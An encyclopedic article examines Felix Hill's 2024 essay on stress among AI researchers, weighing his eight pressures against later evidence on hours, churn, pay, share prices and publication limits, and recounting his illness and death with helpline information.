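# Felix Hill's essay "200Bn Weights of Responsibility" on the stress of working in AI research

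## Felix Hill and the essay of October 2024

*200Bn Weights of Responsibility*, subtitled "The Stress of Working in Modern AI", is an essay of a few pages by Felix Hill, a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. He published it in October 2024, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT. Hill describes eight sources of stress in AI research, including public attention, commercial rivalry and doubt about whether a company will let its scientists publish. He also explains how two bad years of his own led him to the subject.

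ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Google's Gemini is another LLM. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier labs.

The "weights" of the title are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Hill taught the mathematics of them at Cambridge. In the slides for one lecture there, *Situated Language Learning with Policy Gradients*, he writes a network as M(x, θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. Training requires a set of inputs, each with its right answer y, and a cost function C(x, y, θ), which is high when the network's answer is far from y. The training program calculates which way to change each weight to lower the cost, changes them all slightly, and repeats. For an LLM, x is a stretch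 of text and y is what came next. The weights store what the model learns about language in training, and a model with "200Bn weights" has 200 billion of them.

The title is a pun on a model's weights and the weight of responsibility that a person carries. Hill doesn't explain the pun, which his intended readers would probably have understood, and he doesn't say which model he had in mind, if any.

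### From pure mathematics to machines that learn words

Hill took his first two degrees in pure mathematics at Oxford, according to the biography that opens *Deep Learning for Language Understanding* (2020), his lecture in a series DeepMind ran with University College London. *UCL x DeepMind Deep Learning Lecture*, the public notice for the series, describes how he left mathematics after reading the "PDP" books by the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart and becoming very interested in linguistics and psychology. McClelland and Rumelhart modelled the mind as a network of many simple units working in parallel. Hill started graduate school at Cambridge and ended up in the language-processing group, where he wrote a doctorate on how neural networks can learn from unlabelled text. Years later, McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2019) wrote *Extending Machine Language Models toward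 Human-Level Language Understanding*.

As a student, Hill also visited the Montreal laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. The visit was in 2013 according to the lecture notice, but Kyunghyun Cho, then a postdoctoral researcher there, remembers Hill arriving in the early summer of 2014. *Bye, Felix*, a short memoir by Cho (2024), describes their first meeting. Cho was trying to build a neural network that could translate long sentences, and one of his attempts had produced what looked like an interpretable structure inside a sentence. He eagerly showed it to Hill, who had introduced himself as a linguist and computer scientist. Hill told him, with great confidence, that "syntax isn't a thing". Cho included the remark in his slides for years afterwards.

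Hill and Cho went on to write papers together. One, from 2016, included two huge tables of results, and Cho half-jokingly says it started a fashion for such tables that lasted three to five years. By early 2018 Hill was spotting "The Really Enormous Table" in other people's conference papers. He and Cho also did some of the first work on reusing what a network has learned about sentences for new tasks, and built a neural crossword solver.

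Hill's scientific objection to the language models of the time was that they learned by minimising a cost function on a fixed dataset, whereas people learn language interactively, through several senses, because they want to communicate. He set this out in *From Models of Language Understanding to Agents of Language Use*, a talk on his doctoral work. DeepMind hired him in 2016, and there he could build machines that learned more as people do. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) argued that an artificial agent must be able to relate words to the world and to actions for people to instruct it.

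Hill (2017), in *Grounded language learning in simulated worlds*, a talk back at Cambridge, described how such an agent learned language. Starting with no hard-coded knowledge of language or physics, it learned the meanings of concrete nouns and adjectives, then relational words, then longer sequences in which the order mattered. It could apply words to unfamiliar objects and interpret combinations it had never seen. Its learning was slow at first but sped up as its vocabulary grew. This made the agents interesting to psychologists too, and in *Simulating Early Word Learning in Situated Connectionist Agents* Hill, Clark and colleagues used them as models of how infants learn words. Hill thought the approach might eventually scale to a much wider range of natural language, though the first systems to achieve that range learned mostly from text.

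In an *Invited Talk* of 2020, Hill granted that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "can do amazing things with language", but asked whether a model that never connects words to anything it sees or does could really understand them. He spent much of the lecture on why the Transformer, the network design behind BERT and later LLMs, suits language so well. For instance, in "the beetle drove off", a reader can tell only from the verb that the beetle is probably a car. A Transformer handles this by using all the other words in a sentence to represent each one. Meanings also change as they combine. Pets tend to be brown, white or black and fish a silvery grey, yet a pet fish may well be orange. BERT's designers hid about 15% of the words in a text and trained the model to guess them, and Hill showed how much general knowledge a network could absorb that way. At the end, he cautioned that understanding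 needs background knowledge, which does not always come from language.

By March 2021, when he gave the talk *A Developmental Pathway to Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* at Bristol, Hill was a senior research scientist and was moving towards LLMs. His colleague Stephanie Chan lists five papers with Hill in her selected research, dated 2022 to 2025, on how Transformers learn "in context", meaning that they pick up a task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed.

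This background suggests what Hill stood to lose. He had made his career by asking how a learner comes to understand words, and he could test an answer with a simple agent in a simulated room. After 2022, people in his industry cared most about scale, the amount of computation, data and weights that goes into a model. Still, Hill knew from the inside how LLMs worked and kept finding scientific questions to ask about them, rather than resenting them as a bystander.

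### What Hill wrote

Hill opens the essay by describing the AI boom. ChatGPT was approaching 200 million monthly users, and people had visited Gemini almost 320 million times in May 2024. Shoppers could buy AI microwaves, AI toothbrushes and an AI football. Hill writes that this was "both a blessing and a curse" for people in the field, because salaries and share prices had risen but new stresses had come with them. He addresses people who work in AI, whom he jokingly puts at 87% of the world's population "by conservative estimates", and especially researchers.

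Most of the essay is humorous. Hill recalls wanting to cross continents and join an isolated sect, then suspecting that AI had probably infiltrated the meditation retreats too. He jokes less towards the end, where he turns to his own health, and he is also serious early on, when he explains what he hopes to achieve. He still considers AI research a "wonderful, fulfilling profession" that could help answer great questions of science and philosophy, and he wants talking about its stresses to make life a little more joyful for the people lucky enough to be in it. The essay is not an attack on AI or a resignation letter.

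The pressures come in this order:

1. No escape from the subject: friends of friends, the news and television adverts all bring AI up when a researcher wants to rest.
2. Competition: a few large companies are racing to build the best LLM, and that is stressful whichever of them pays your salary.
3. Effect on company profits: a small change in a model's performance can move an employer's market value by billions of dollars.
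4. Money: sudden wealth can bring anxiety, especially to people who chose research for other reasons.
5. No role for scientists: scale does so much of the work that it is hard to do science that makes LLMs better.
6. Uncertain publication: a useful trick may now be a trade secret, so researchers cannot tell what will become of their ideas.
7. Startups as a false exit: founding a company looks like a way out, but it is lonely and stressful in its own right.
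8. Social anxiety: huge teams and high churn, the rate at which staff leave, are hard on people who find groups difficult.

Hill describes his own illness between his discussions of startups and social anxiety, and ends by appealing for a more candid conversation about stress.

The list is uneven as evidence, since it comes from one senior researcher and includes no data on how his colleagues felt. Hill draws some points from his own experience. He writes that he knows the loneliness of being a founder, and that not knowing the fate of his ideas caused him "immense stress". Other points rely on conversations. He says most of the researchers he had spoken to agreed with him about the importance of publishing, but he doesn't give a number. He knows social anxiety only through friends and colleagues, and counts himself lucky never to have had it. His many links are mostly to news stories, Wikipedia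 and company websites, and none is to a study of stress at work.

That is a reasonable way to write a blog post, and readers can check much of what he asserts. Share prices, salaries, publication policies and staff departures leave a public record, so anyone can see whether they changed after 2022 as he describes. It is much harder to infer from those facts how people feel. Hill compares AI research in 2024 with AI research a few years earlier, but not with medicine, law or any other demanding job, and he does not rank the eight pressures by the harm they do.

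Other researchers have recognised some of what Hill describes, but not all of it. Elisa G. de Lope, a machine-learning researcher who had recently moved from a university to an industrial laboratory, responded to him in *On the weight of AI*. She immediately recognised the competition, and admits to a "naïve belief" that industry had spared its scientists the stress she associated with academia. However, she thinks that public attention falls on researchers in the main American cities and not on those in Europe. But Hill was also in Europe, working in London. As a DeepMind employee he may have attracted attention that other European researchers don't, or he and de Lope may have moved in different social circles, but two people are too few to tell.

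Hill does not use the word "burnout" in the essay, though it is easy to read burnout into it. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. Depression is a different condition, an illness that can arise whether or not anything is wrong at work. Hill writes about stress and anxiety, which he suspects "may ultimately be the same thing", and separately about depression. A person can have burnout and depression at once, but a survey of burnout among AI staff would not measure the depression he describes.

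### His illness and death

Hill writes that he became severely mentally ill in 2023, with an acute psychosis followed by a long period of anxiety and depression. He calls stress a likely factor. His mother died in April of that year after a long illness with Alzheimer's disease. He credits his employers with understanding his situation and giving him "continual therapeutic and moral support" while he recovered.

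Hill formed his views on stress in AI during those two years, while he was trying to relearn how to be a researcher. This gave him reason to examine closely what his colleagues may have taken for granted, but it also means that neither he nor his readers can clearly separate the strain of the job from the strain of being ill and bereaved while doing it.

Hill died by suicide in early December 2024, aged about 40. Some websites, including me.sh's *felix hill*, wrongly give the date as January 2025, but Cho wrote his memoir on 9 December 2024, though he could not bring himself to post it until 31 December. Suicide has many causes, and the essay cannot show that work caused his death. Anyone who is struggling or worried about someone else can call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or 988 in the United States, at any hour.

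## Competition, money and public attention

As an example of public attention, Hill describes going to a friend's 40th birthday party when he was unwell and plainly didn't want to talk. A small queue formed around him anyway because the guests knew he worked for DeepMind. Bankers, lawyers, doctors and management consultants all wanted his opinion of ChatGPT, though he would rather have talked about football or 80s music. Hill writes that few of them said they used LLMs directly in their work, but they felt sure that the field was changing and that they should keep up with it.

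Hill found the interest flattering, but AI was the subject he was trying hardest not to think about. He had long since stopped watching the news for fear of triggering his anxiety, but AI also appeared in the adverts when he watched football or a detective series. For most people, a hard day's work is easier to bear if they can think about something else for a few hours afterwards. Psychologists who study work call this "psychological detachment". Someone who cannot detach goes back to work the next morning without having recovered, even if the work is no harder than before.

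Doctors have always had to put up with something similar at parties. But it reached AI researchers within about two years, and many of them had chosen the subject when it was obscure.

Later accounts of people who cannot switch off mostly attribute the problem to the job rather than to public curiosity about AI. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), a summary of interviews by the BBC, describes Meta staff who felt on call even when they weren't working. Segal and Rachitsky (2026), in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, a survey for Lenny's Newsletter, borrow the phrase "smiling exhaustion" for people who enjoy their work but cannot switch off from it. There is little evidence about the effect of public curiosity beyond Hill's own account, and Elisa de Lope doubted that researchers elsewhere in Europe attract much of it.

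### Competition and long hours

Hill writes that competition between the large companies can make AI research "feel like participating in a war". He qualifies the comparison, saying that he doesn't mean physical combat and that the parallels are "genuine, if somewhat tenuous".

It seems fair to call the comparison with war tenuous, because AI researchers are not shot at and can resign. But it does capture how a researcher in a race cannot safely slow down alone, since a rival may be spending the weekend on the same idea. Elsewhere in the essay, Hill describes small improvements as weapons in the "LLM wars", which gives companies a reason to keep them secret, and writes of colleagues leaving for "enemy" research groups.

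A year later several other researchers made the same comparison. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, a Wall Street Journal report (Olson and Bobrowsky, October 2025), found that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said people fill their free time with work without being ordered to, because they know they are in "a competition against time" and don't want to leave any good idea unexplored. Josh Batson of Anthropic said the work was also hard to schedule, because nobody knows quite what a training run will produce until it has finished.

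The report names one interviewee besides Sewak and Batson, Aparna Chennapragada of Microsoft. It does not give the number of unnamed workers or include any company's reply about the hours. Olson and Bobrowsky write that a relatively small group works the extreme schedules, and that many of these people improve the core models or build new products on them. Members of this group often keep working after lower-paid colleagues have gone home. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) makes the same qualification and adds that long hours and nights in the office are old habits in the technology industry.

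The BBC's interviews from August 2026 give similar accounts. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees said major pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, TechSpot reports. A former OpenAI employee worked at least 70 hours most weeks there and now works 50 to 60 at another AI startup, except before releases. Workers at Meta used another military term, "drafted", to describe how managers moved people onto AI teams with little warning.

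TechSpot gives no total of interviewees either. It describes four individually: the former OpenAI employee, one current and one former Meta employee, and Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026. Shali complained instead about engineering systems that failed at night because Google had moved computing resources to AI projects. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment.

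So the public evidence on hours comes down to self-reports from seven identifiable people and an unknown number of others. Some may exaggerate. KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley* mentions employers who use a 72-hour week as a recruitment filter, which gives job seekers a reason to overstate their hours. Card data from the expenses company Ramp show a surge in Saturday food orders from restaurants in the San Francisco area, but they don't separate the AI labs from other companies. An employer's own advice is less likely to be boasting. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the staff working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, as Fortune (2025) reported. That is well short of a hundred hours, but he was recommending it to a whole team, not describing its most driven members.

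### Churn

Competition also breaks up teams. Hill wrote that an established team often works as a safety net for people with social anxiety. Turnover could destroy such a team "overnight", and he thought that losing reliable allies to a rival damaged trust.

Prominent researchers were still changing employers in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Google lost two of them to rivals in a single month. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic. Meta had spent heavily on recruits for its new superintelligence group, and several of them soon left. Like Hill, Axios describes the harm this movement does, saying that research depends on trust and stable teams, and that frequent departures unsettle the people who remain.

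Figures for whole companies need more care. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. This is real churn, since Meta replaced hundreds of people and ended up with seven fewer. The same count puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, but growth alone could explain that figure, because the count also has Anthropic's research staff growing by about 150% in the year. If a lab starts with 100 researchers, hires 150 more at an even rate over twelve months and loses nobody, the median researcher at the end of the year has been there for ten months, or about 0.8 years. A socially anxious researcher may still find it hard to work in a team where most people are new, though that is a different difficulty from losing friends to a competitor.

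### Share prices

Hill says researchers in industry used to affect their employer's profits directly perhaps once a decade. By 2024, he argues, investors based companies' valuations so heavily on their LLMs that even small, brief changes in a model's performance could move a company's market value by billions of dollars. Researchers' training had not prepared them to have this much effect on their employers' finances.

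His evidence is a link to a news story about Alphabet, Google's parent company, which lost about $90 billion, or roughly 5% of its market value, on 26 February 2024. Its shares fell 4.5% that day, according to Nairametrics (2024). Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports a 5.4% fall in the company's value since the previous Thursday, from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.3%.

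Investors were reacting to a public embarrassment, however, rather than to a small change in performance. Gemini had been producing historically inaccurate pictures, sometimes replacing white people with people of other races, and Google had switched off its image generation after users complained. The example supports the claim that a model's visible behaviour can cost its maker tens of billions of dollars, which is weaker than Hill's. It also supports his view that these stakes are stressful for staff, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that teams had been "working around the clock" to fix the problem.

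An earlier case relates slightly more to model performance. In February 2023 Google's first chatbot, Bard, made a mistake in its first advert, which Bove (2023) reported under the headline *A robot's $100 billion error*. The mistake was small, and every LLM of the time made mistakes, but this one mattered because Google had chosen that answer to show off the product.

The largest fall came after the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in January 2025. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, closed down 16.86% on 27 January, a loss of $589 billion in market value (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025). NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* calls it the biggest one-day loss for any company in American history. Nvidia's loss was more than six times Alphabet's in dollars and more than three times Alphabet's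 in percentage terms.

R1 was about as good as the best American models at mathematical and scientific reasoning, but Taboga (2026) argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that markets were reacting partly to how cheap it appeared to be. The estimated cost of training its base model was about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research, compared with a common estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. If labs could train good models for so little, they might need far fewer chips. This research result did move the market, but it was a large result, later analysts doubted the figures, and the company that lost the money did not employ the researchers.

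Two later releases fit Hill's claim better. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it quickly topped a widely followed leaderboard. A week later, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google’s revenge* that Alphabet's shares had risen 11% in five days and that Nvidia had lost as much as $250 billion in market value in one morning. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Alphabet's shares fell 6.5% over the days around the release, but those of the rival Chinese lab Zhipu fell 35.1%. Until then, Zhipu had owned the highest-scoring open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Taboga suggests that labs like Zhipu are exposed because they have little to sell except the model. He also warns that both periods he studied contained other major news, including company earnings and, in July 2026, a renewed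 conflict between the United States and Iran, so the falls don't measure the effect of the models alone.

An average over many releases is less vulnerable to that problem. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) compared firms whose share prices tend to rise with the world's use of AI with firms whose prices do not. Around releases by the leading developers, the most exposed firms outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. The gap shrank to 0.9% after they adjusted for other known influences on share prices, and the evidence for the smaller figure is fairly weak. Lesser releases had a smaller effect.

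Investors respond to new frontier models and to scandals, but none of this evidence covers the minor improvements that Hill says make up most LLM research. A typical researcher would struggle to trace any change in their company's share price to their own work, though they may still feel the pressure as one of the hundreds of people behind the next release.

### Money, and startups as a way out

Hill writes that most AI researchers, especially older ones, did not go into research to make money. He grants that high pay for a job you love sounds like a cure for everything, but thinks it can also "provoke intense anxiety", particularly when people can't control what is driving up their pay, or when the same forces make them love the job less. He doesn't explain why control matters. A likely reason is that people who can't control the cause of their high pay can't tell how long it will last,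 so they can't relax.

宁's economic account of AI pay would justify the worry. On this view, a company pays a star researcher less for what they produce than for what it would lose if a competitor hired them. The premium comes from working at the industry's narrowest bottleneck, so it moves when the bottleneck does, even if the researcher is as able as ever. Some researchers told Axios that their bargaining power could shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of developing models. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, says that clients who are doing very well often ask her what happens if that changes.

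AI researchers have had much more money to worry about since Hill wrote. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million to top researchers. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed the offers and called them cheap for the value involved. Accounts filed by OpenAI's British company are firmer evidence, and they cover staff in London, Hill's own city. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, which summarises a Guardian report, gives £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares for 2025. Average pay had been £1.1 million the year before. Averages can hide very unequal pay. Two thirds of the 2025 money came as shares, whose value depends on what investors think of OpenAI and hardly at all on what one researcher in London does.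 Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month.

Many people will find it hard to sympathise. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, asks whether you would work 80 hours or more a week for one to three years if you could then walk away with $10 million, and answers that for most people it is "obviously yes". This is a serious objection to calling the long hours unjust. The people Olson and Bobrowsky interviewed repeatedly said they chose these hours, though many also said the grind had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. They could earn a good living elsewhere, as the former OpenAI employee with the 50-hour week has found.

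The bargain is less clear for lower-ranking employees. Nobody knows at the start which company will produce the $10 million, and 宁 points out that when a large company hires a startup's leaders without buying the startup, ordinary employees may find their share options worthless. A former Meta employee told the BBC that the only way to refuse a transfer to an AI team was to quit. In any case, the objection doesn't refute Hill's claim. He calls researchers lucky and never says they deserve more, and a job can be worth taking for the pay and still be just as stressful.

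Hill considers leaving to found a company a viable choice for ambitious researchers who dislike the race. But he doubts that it reduces stress, and points out that many well-funded AI startups fail.

Lilian Weng's departure from Thinking Machines Lab in 2026 supports his point. She had worked at OpenAI before helping to found the company, and she was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. According to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, she told colleagues that she could no longer keep up the pace a startup demands and had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. Axios notes that she was reported days later to be rejoining OpenAI for a more focused role.

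Founders as a group look better off than this. Segal and Rachitsky found them the happiest people in their survey, with 71% optimistic about their careers against 48.7% of all respondents, and suspect this is because founders control their own work. That fits fairly well with what Hill says about money. Yet 47% of founders were at least moderately burned out. The survey also left out people whose startups had already failed, who would presumably have lowered the average.

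### Surveys of burnout

Among all the technology workers in the same survey, the share reporting burnout rose from 44.7% in 2025 to 55.7% in 2026. Segal and Rachitsky count anyone who chose "moderately", "very" or "completely" burned out. In 2026, slightly more than half of this group chose "moderately", and the rest, 26.2% of all respondents, chose one of the two stronger answers. Still, 42.6% of respondents enjoyed their work "very much" or "extremely".

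The respondents chose to take part, so people with strong feelings about their jobs may be overrepresented. They also rated their own burnout with a single label, which is cruder than measuring exhaustion, detachment and effectiveness separately. Most importantly for Hill's argument, they are not lab researchers. The survey's "researchers" are among the most worried about losing their jobs to AI, but they seem to be people who study customers for product teams. An 11-point rise in a year is hard to ignore as a sign of the industry's mood, but it doesn't show whether the people who train frontier models are more burned out than the people who use them.

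There seems to be no published survey of stress among frontier-lab researchers. *From Gains to Strains* (2025) asked people in software development to rate four statements about burnout and others about their autonomy and the time they had to learn AI tools. It deliberately recruited a broad group, including machine-learning practitioners and AI developers, but it studied the effect of adopting AI at work, not the strain of building it in a frontier lab.

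Someone could survey AI researchers about stress. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers contacted all 2,652 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018 and asked for their predictions about AI. The people who replied were more likely to work at universities than those who didn't reply. A stress survey that recruited in the same way would probably miss many of the people Hill was writing about, and those working 90 hours a week might be the least likely to answer.

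## Research when scale dominates and publication is restricted

Of the pressures Hill lists, two apply mainly to scientists. They may have little to add to a model that improves through scale, and their employers may not let them publish what they find. The others, such as rivalry, long hours and sudden money, would be stressful in most jobs.

Under the heading "No role for scientists", Hill argues that LLMs get better mostly because companies make them bigger. To test another way of improving them, a scientist would often have to train the largest models repeatedly under different conditions. Even the largest companies can't afford that, so the scientist's work comes to seem irrelevant. Hill writes that this can feel "soul-destroyingly intractable" to someone used to working in a team of five to ten people, and he thinks the situation is even worse for academics.

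Rough arithmetic supports Hill. To learn which of four ideas help, alone or in combination, a team would have to train 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, with each idea either included or left out. At GPT-4's estimated $79 million a run, that would cost about $1.26 billion. Labs therefore try ideas on small models and scale up the promising ones, so "can't afford" is a little too strong. But an idea that works in a small model may not help in a large one, and the scientist may never get the large run needed to find out.

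Hill considers science relevant only if it "immediately makes LLMs better", so a discovery about why LLMs behave as they do would not count until someone used it to improve them.

### The bitter lesson

Hill writes that leading LLM researchers were already endorsing the "bitter lesson" of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Hill sums up the lesson as "almost no innovation is required beyond scale". Sutton (2019) makes a more limited argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

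Sutton cites the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton concedes that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term, and is personally satisfying to the researcher". But he says the gains later level off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach.

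Research is still necessary. Somebody had to invent self-play, and Sutton wants researchers to look for more methods that can discover things on their own. He tells researchers what not to build into their systems, but the version of his argument that Hill reports implies that they needn't build much at all. Hill didn't believe that version, and says in a parenthesis that substantive innovation is surely possible.

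Sutton's concession about the short term might encourage a scientist who wants to improve LLMs immediately, but he thought massively more computation would become available in slightly longer than a typical research project takes. When companies keep replacing their models with larger ones, a shortcut can become obsolete before the researcher finishes testing it.

Hill wrote a more cheerful piece on these issues, *The Bittersweet Lesson* (2024), in the same month as the essay on stress. It discusses "inductive bias", the assumptions in a network's design that make some patterns easier to learn than others. In "The banana is yellow", the word "yellow" depends on "banana", two words earlier. Adding seven "verys" before "yellow" increases the distance to nine. Such long links are rare, and the median distance across languages is only one or two words. Recurrent networks, an older design that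 reads a sentence word by word, favour short links and so have the right bias for language. Transformers, according to Hill, lack this bias, yet they do better. He explains that short links are so common that a good general learner picks them up without help, while a bias towards them makes long links harder to learn.

Hill says designers can still do more than remove assumptions, because computation and data will always be limited and better designs can make more of them. He advises researchers to look for designs that improve scale, learning or search. His example is self-attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others. To understand "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", a reader has to try different senses of "flies" and "like". Hill thinks self-attention lets a network search through these senses in parallel, and he finds this a beautiful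 reflection of how language works.

Hill may have understated how much designers still build into models. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, point out that a Transformer also needs a way to represent the positions of words. Most schemes for this are fixed rather than learned, and build in their designers' assumption that nearby words matter more. If so, Hill was wrong to say that Transformers have no bias towards short links, but his view that design matters has more support than he realised.

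LLMs are also a doubtful example of Sutton's lesson. In a talk in March, the computational linguist Anna Rogers (2026) objected to his analogy with games. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but a language model can't generate the facts in a text, which have to keep coming from people. Peike Li quotes Sutton complaining in September 2025 that LLMs learn from training data and not from experience. So the researchers Hill had in mind may have been citing Sutton in support of systems he doesn't think follow his advice. Knowing this would only slightly reassure a scientist whose employer is spending its money on LLMs anyway.

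### What small models can show

Hill's research is a good test of whether scientists need the largest models. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), with Hill as last author, examines why LLMs can learn in context when nobody designed them to. The team suspected that the cause lay partly in the training text. A rare word, such as the name of a minor character in a novel, tends to come in bursts, absent for chapters and then repeated several times on a page. A model that has seldom seen the name before does best by using the earlier text on that page.

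To test this, they trained small Transformers on pictures instead of text. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight labeled characters and then a ninth for the model to label. In a "bursty" sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could find its label in the sequence. Another character also appeared three times, to stop the model from repeating the most common label. In other sequences, the characters were chosen at random, and the model usually had to rely on what it had stored in its weights.

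The team then measured the two ways of learning separately. For learning in context, they showed the model four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with one character labelled 0 and the other 1 at random, and asked it to label another example of one of them. A guess would be right half the time. For learning in the weights, they asked about a familiar character with no example of it in the sequence, where a guess would usually have a 1 in 1,600 chance of being right.

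Burstier training data made the models better at learning in context and worse at remembering. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and in-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights never learned in context from this data, and Transformers did so only with the right data.

LLMs do both kinds of learning, so the trade-off needed explaining. A single model could do both when some characters were much more common than others. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the character at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. When α is 0, all the characters are equally common, and the models learned only in context. When α is 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the most common, and the tenth a tenth as often. With α around 1, a model could learn new characters in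 context and remember the common ones, though it never memorised the rare ones. Word frequencies in many natural languages also have an α of about 1.

The standard model had 12 layers with a width of 64. If the layers had the usual proportions, they held about 600,000 weights, not counting the part that processed the images. Hill's title refers to 200 billion, more than 300,000 times as many. The experiment used handwritten characters rather than text, and LLMs may acquire the ability differently, but it produced a plausible and testable explanation for something that had puzzled people who could afford the largest models.

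This result would still fail Hill's test of relevance. To improve a product with it, someone would have to change an LLM's training text, perhaps by making it burstier, and check that the model got better at things users want without getting worse at others. Memory could suffer, since burstiness damaged it in the small models. A convincing check would need a full-sized training run, with the expense Hill complained about.

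Hill also saw a scientific use for LLMs that doesn't depend on improving them. In *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024), dated two months before the essay on stress, he treats the success of Transformers as circumstantial evidence for the theories of language they resemble, and he wants linguists to examine those theories more closely. This research could matter to a linguist even if it never improved Gemini, but a company racing to improve Gemini has less reason to fund it.

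### Execution and automation

Nathan Lambert, who was training open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, described a related frustration in 2025. According to a reader's published notes on his essay *Burning Out*, he thought researchers often want to innovate when they should be grinding out something they know can work. A competitive lab needs its own tools and recipes, computing power, data and people who each know a great deal. Easy improvements have become harder and more expensive to find. On this account, scientists have plenty to do, but much of it is careful execution, which someone who chose research for the ideas may not enjoy. The notes also give passion as one reason researchers work so hard.

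Hill did not discuss whether AI systems might do the research themselves. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to Decrypt's account of the report, the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The lab credited an unusually good score for one Gemini 4 model to more computation and organisational investment, which is roughly what Hill would have expected. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

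The 88% figure doesn't measure how much science is left for people, because "steering" could mean choosing the research question or approving a one-line fix, and code is only part of research. Making code easier to produce also doesn't lower the cost of a training run. If AI systems help everyone produce more ideas for the same few runs, a scientist may find it even harder to get an idea tested.

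### From papers to trade secrets

When a scientist's idea does work, the company may want to keep it secret. Suppose a trick cuts the computation for a $79 million training run by 2%. It saves about $1.6 million, and saves money again on every later run. Finding it may have taken dozens of failed experiments, but a rival could copy it from a paper in days. A patent would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see how a rival trains its models. OpenAI, a rival of Google, built the GPT models on the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. This is the background to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

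Hill accepts that a company can have good reasons for secrecy, and calls the question "nuanced". But he complains that researchers often have "no sense of the destiny of their own ideas". This uncertainty may be harder to bear than a clear rule, because people who know from the start that a project is secret can decide whether to take it on, rather than finding out after a year of work. Meanwhile, someone elsewhere may publish the same idea and get the credit. Papers also show future employers what a researcher has done, which matters in an industry with so much churn. Hill links to his own post about Newton's distaste for publishing, though Newton, unlike these researchers, could decide what to hold back.

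DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford, according to figures reported by Sifted, a news site about European startups. In April 2025, six months after Hill's essay, the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. According to Xataka On, the delays applied to generative AI work that the company considered "strategic". ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* also mentions a ban on papers that reveal secrets about Gemini.

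All these accounts retell one newspaper's interviews with seven people, and they don't reveal how many papers the rules stopped.

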